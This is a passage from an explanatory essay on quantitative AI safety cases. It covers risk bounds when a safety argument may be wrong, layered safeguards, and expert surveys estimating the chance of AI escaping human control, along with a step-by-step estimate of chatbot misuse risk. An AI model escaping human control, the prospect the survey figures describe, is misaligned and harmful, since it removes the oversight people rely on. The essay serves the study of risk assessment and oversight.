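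The chance that at least one of the four claims is wrong can't be more than the sum of the separate chances, which is 8.1%, whether or not the errors are connected. Making the proof perfect would only lower this limit to 8.0%, so the company should spend its money on finding out how far the model can be compressed.

A safety case can also include a probability in its main claim. Suppose a company has an argument that the chance of a disaster is at most *p*, and that there is a chance *d* that the argument is wrong. If it is wrong, we know nothing, so the cautious assumption is that disaster is certain. The overall chance of a disaster is then at most

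(1 − *d*) × *p* + *d*

With *p* at one in 10,000 and *d* at 1%, this comes to 1.01%. If the company improves its proof until *p* is one in a million, the result only falls to 1.0001%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from doubt about the argument. To claim an overall risk of one in 5,000, the company would need both numbers to be about one in 10,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a world model that includes people.

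The cautious assumption is often too pessimistic, because a flawed argument doesn't make disaster certain. If the company has a second safeguard that would prevent nine disasters in ten even when the main argument fails, the 1% of doubt contributes only a 0.1% chance of disaster. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to use several layers of different guards makes sense, provided the layers don't share weaknesses.

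Like the chance ε that a world model is wrong, the value of *d* can't be derived from the proof, so in practice people who know the system well have to estimate it.

Developers have policies that are less ambitious than a safety case that states a probability. Gekker and colleagues mention the scaling policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a source of thresholds that could trigger closer oversight. A company can use such a threshold to decide when a model is capable enough to need stronger protection. A quantitative guarantee would have to go further and establish the chance of harm once that protection is in place.

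### What expert estimates of catastrophe can tell us

People do put numbers on the overall risk from AI. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a survey of national security professionals. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that dozens of respondents put the chance of AI escaping human control at 10% or more. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority also thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership.

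*85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026) reports that the survey's 111 respondents answered 70 questions between the end of April and the middle of July. Some form of regulation had the support of 93%, and 85% wanted oversight to begin before AI systems reach a threshold of advanced capability. They had little faith that institutions were ready to provide this oversight, and complained of too little money for testing, no independent process and a lack of reliable benchmarks for the strongest models. The institute adds that reliable ways of verifying AI don't yet exist. By verifying, it means checking what AI companies say about their models, which is a broader task than formal verification and has to come first in most cases.

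The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and has Max Tegmark as its president, supported the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer its 70 questions, though that doesn't make their answers wrong. Other experts are much less worried. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) notes that even specialists are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk, and surveys AI experts to find out why.

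An estimate of 10% and a proven limit of 10% can be shown wrong in different ways. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 1,000 days and it rains on 300 of them, we know her forecasts are unreliable. But humanity can lose control of AI at most once, so neither outcome would show that a 10% estimate was wrong.

Asking more people doesn't solve this. Averaging 111 answers removes much of the error from individual quirks, but none of the error everybody shares. If they have all read the same reports and nobody has thought of a certain danger, the average will leave it out.

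An analyst can make a risk estimate easier to examine by breaking it into steps. To estimate the chance that a criminal group uses a chatbot to cause a disaster, the analyst might multiply three numbers: the chance that the group tries, the chance that the chatbot gives it the missing help, and the chance that the attack then succeeds. Records of past attacks can inform the first number, and tests on the model can inform the second. There may be no data for the third, so experts have to guess.

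Suppose the experts are unsure about the three probabilities and put each between 1% and 10%. The product could then be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand. If somebody could prove that each step had at most a 10% chance, given that the earlier steps had happened, one in a thousand would be a proven limit for that group and that route. If the figures are guesses, that limit is only as reliable as the least reliable guess, and it doesn't cover routes left out of the calculation.

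Nuclear engineers use the same kind of calculation, but they can look up how often a type of pump has failed over thousands of years of combined service. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they may learn little about a new version from the records of the previous one. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows which number most needs better evidence. If new tests showed that the chatbot's help was useful to one group in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the highest estimate would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, even without new evidence about the criminals.
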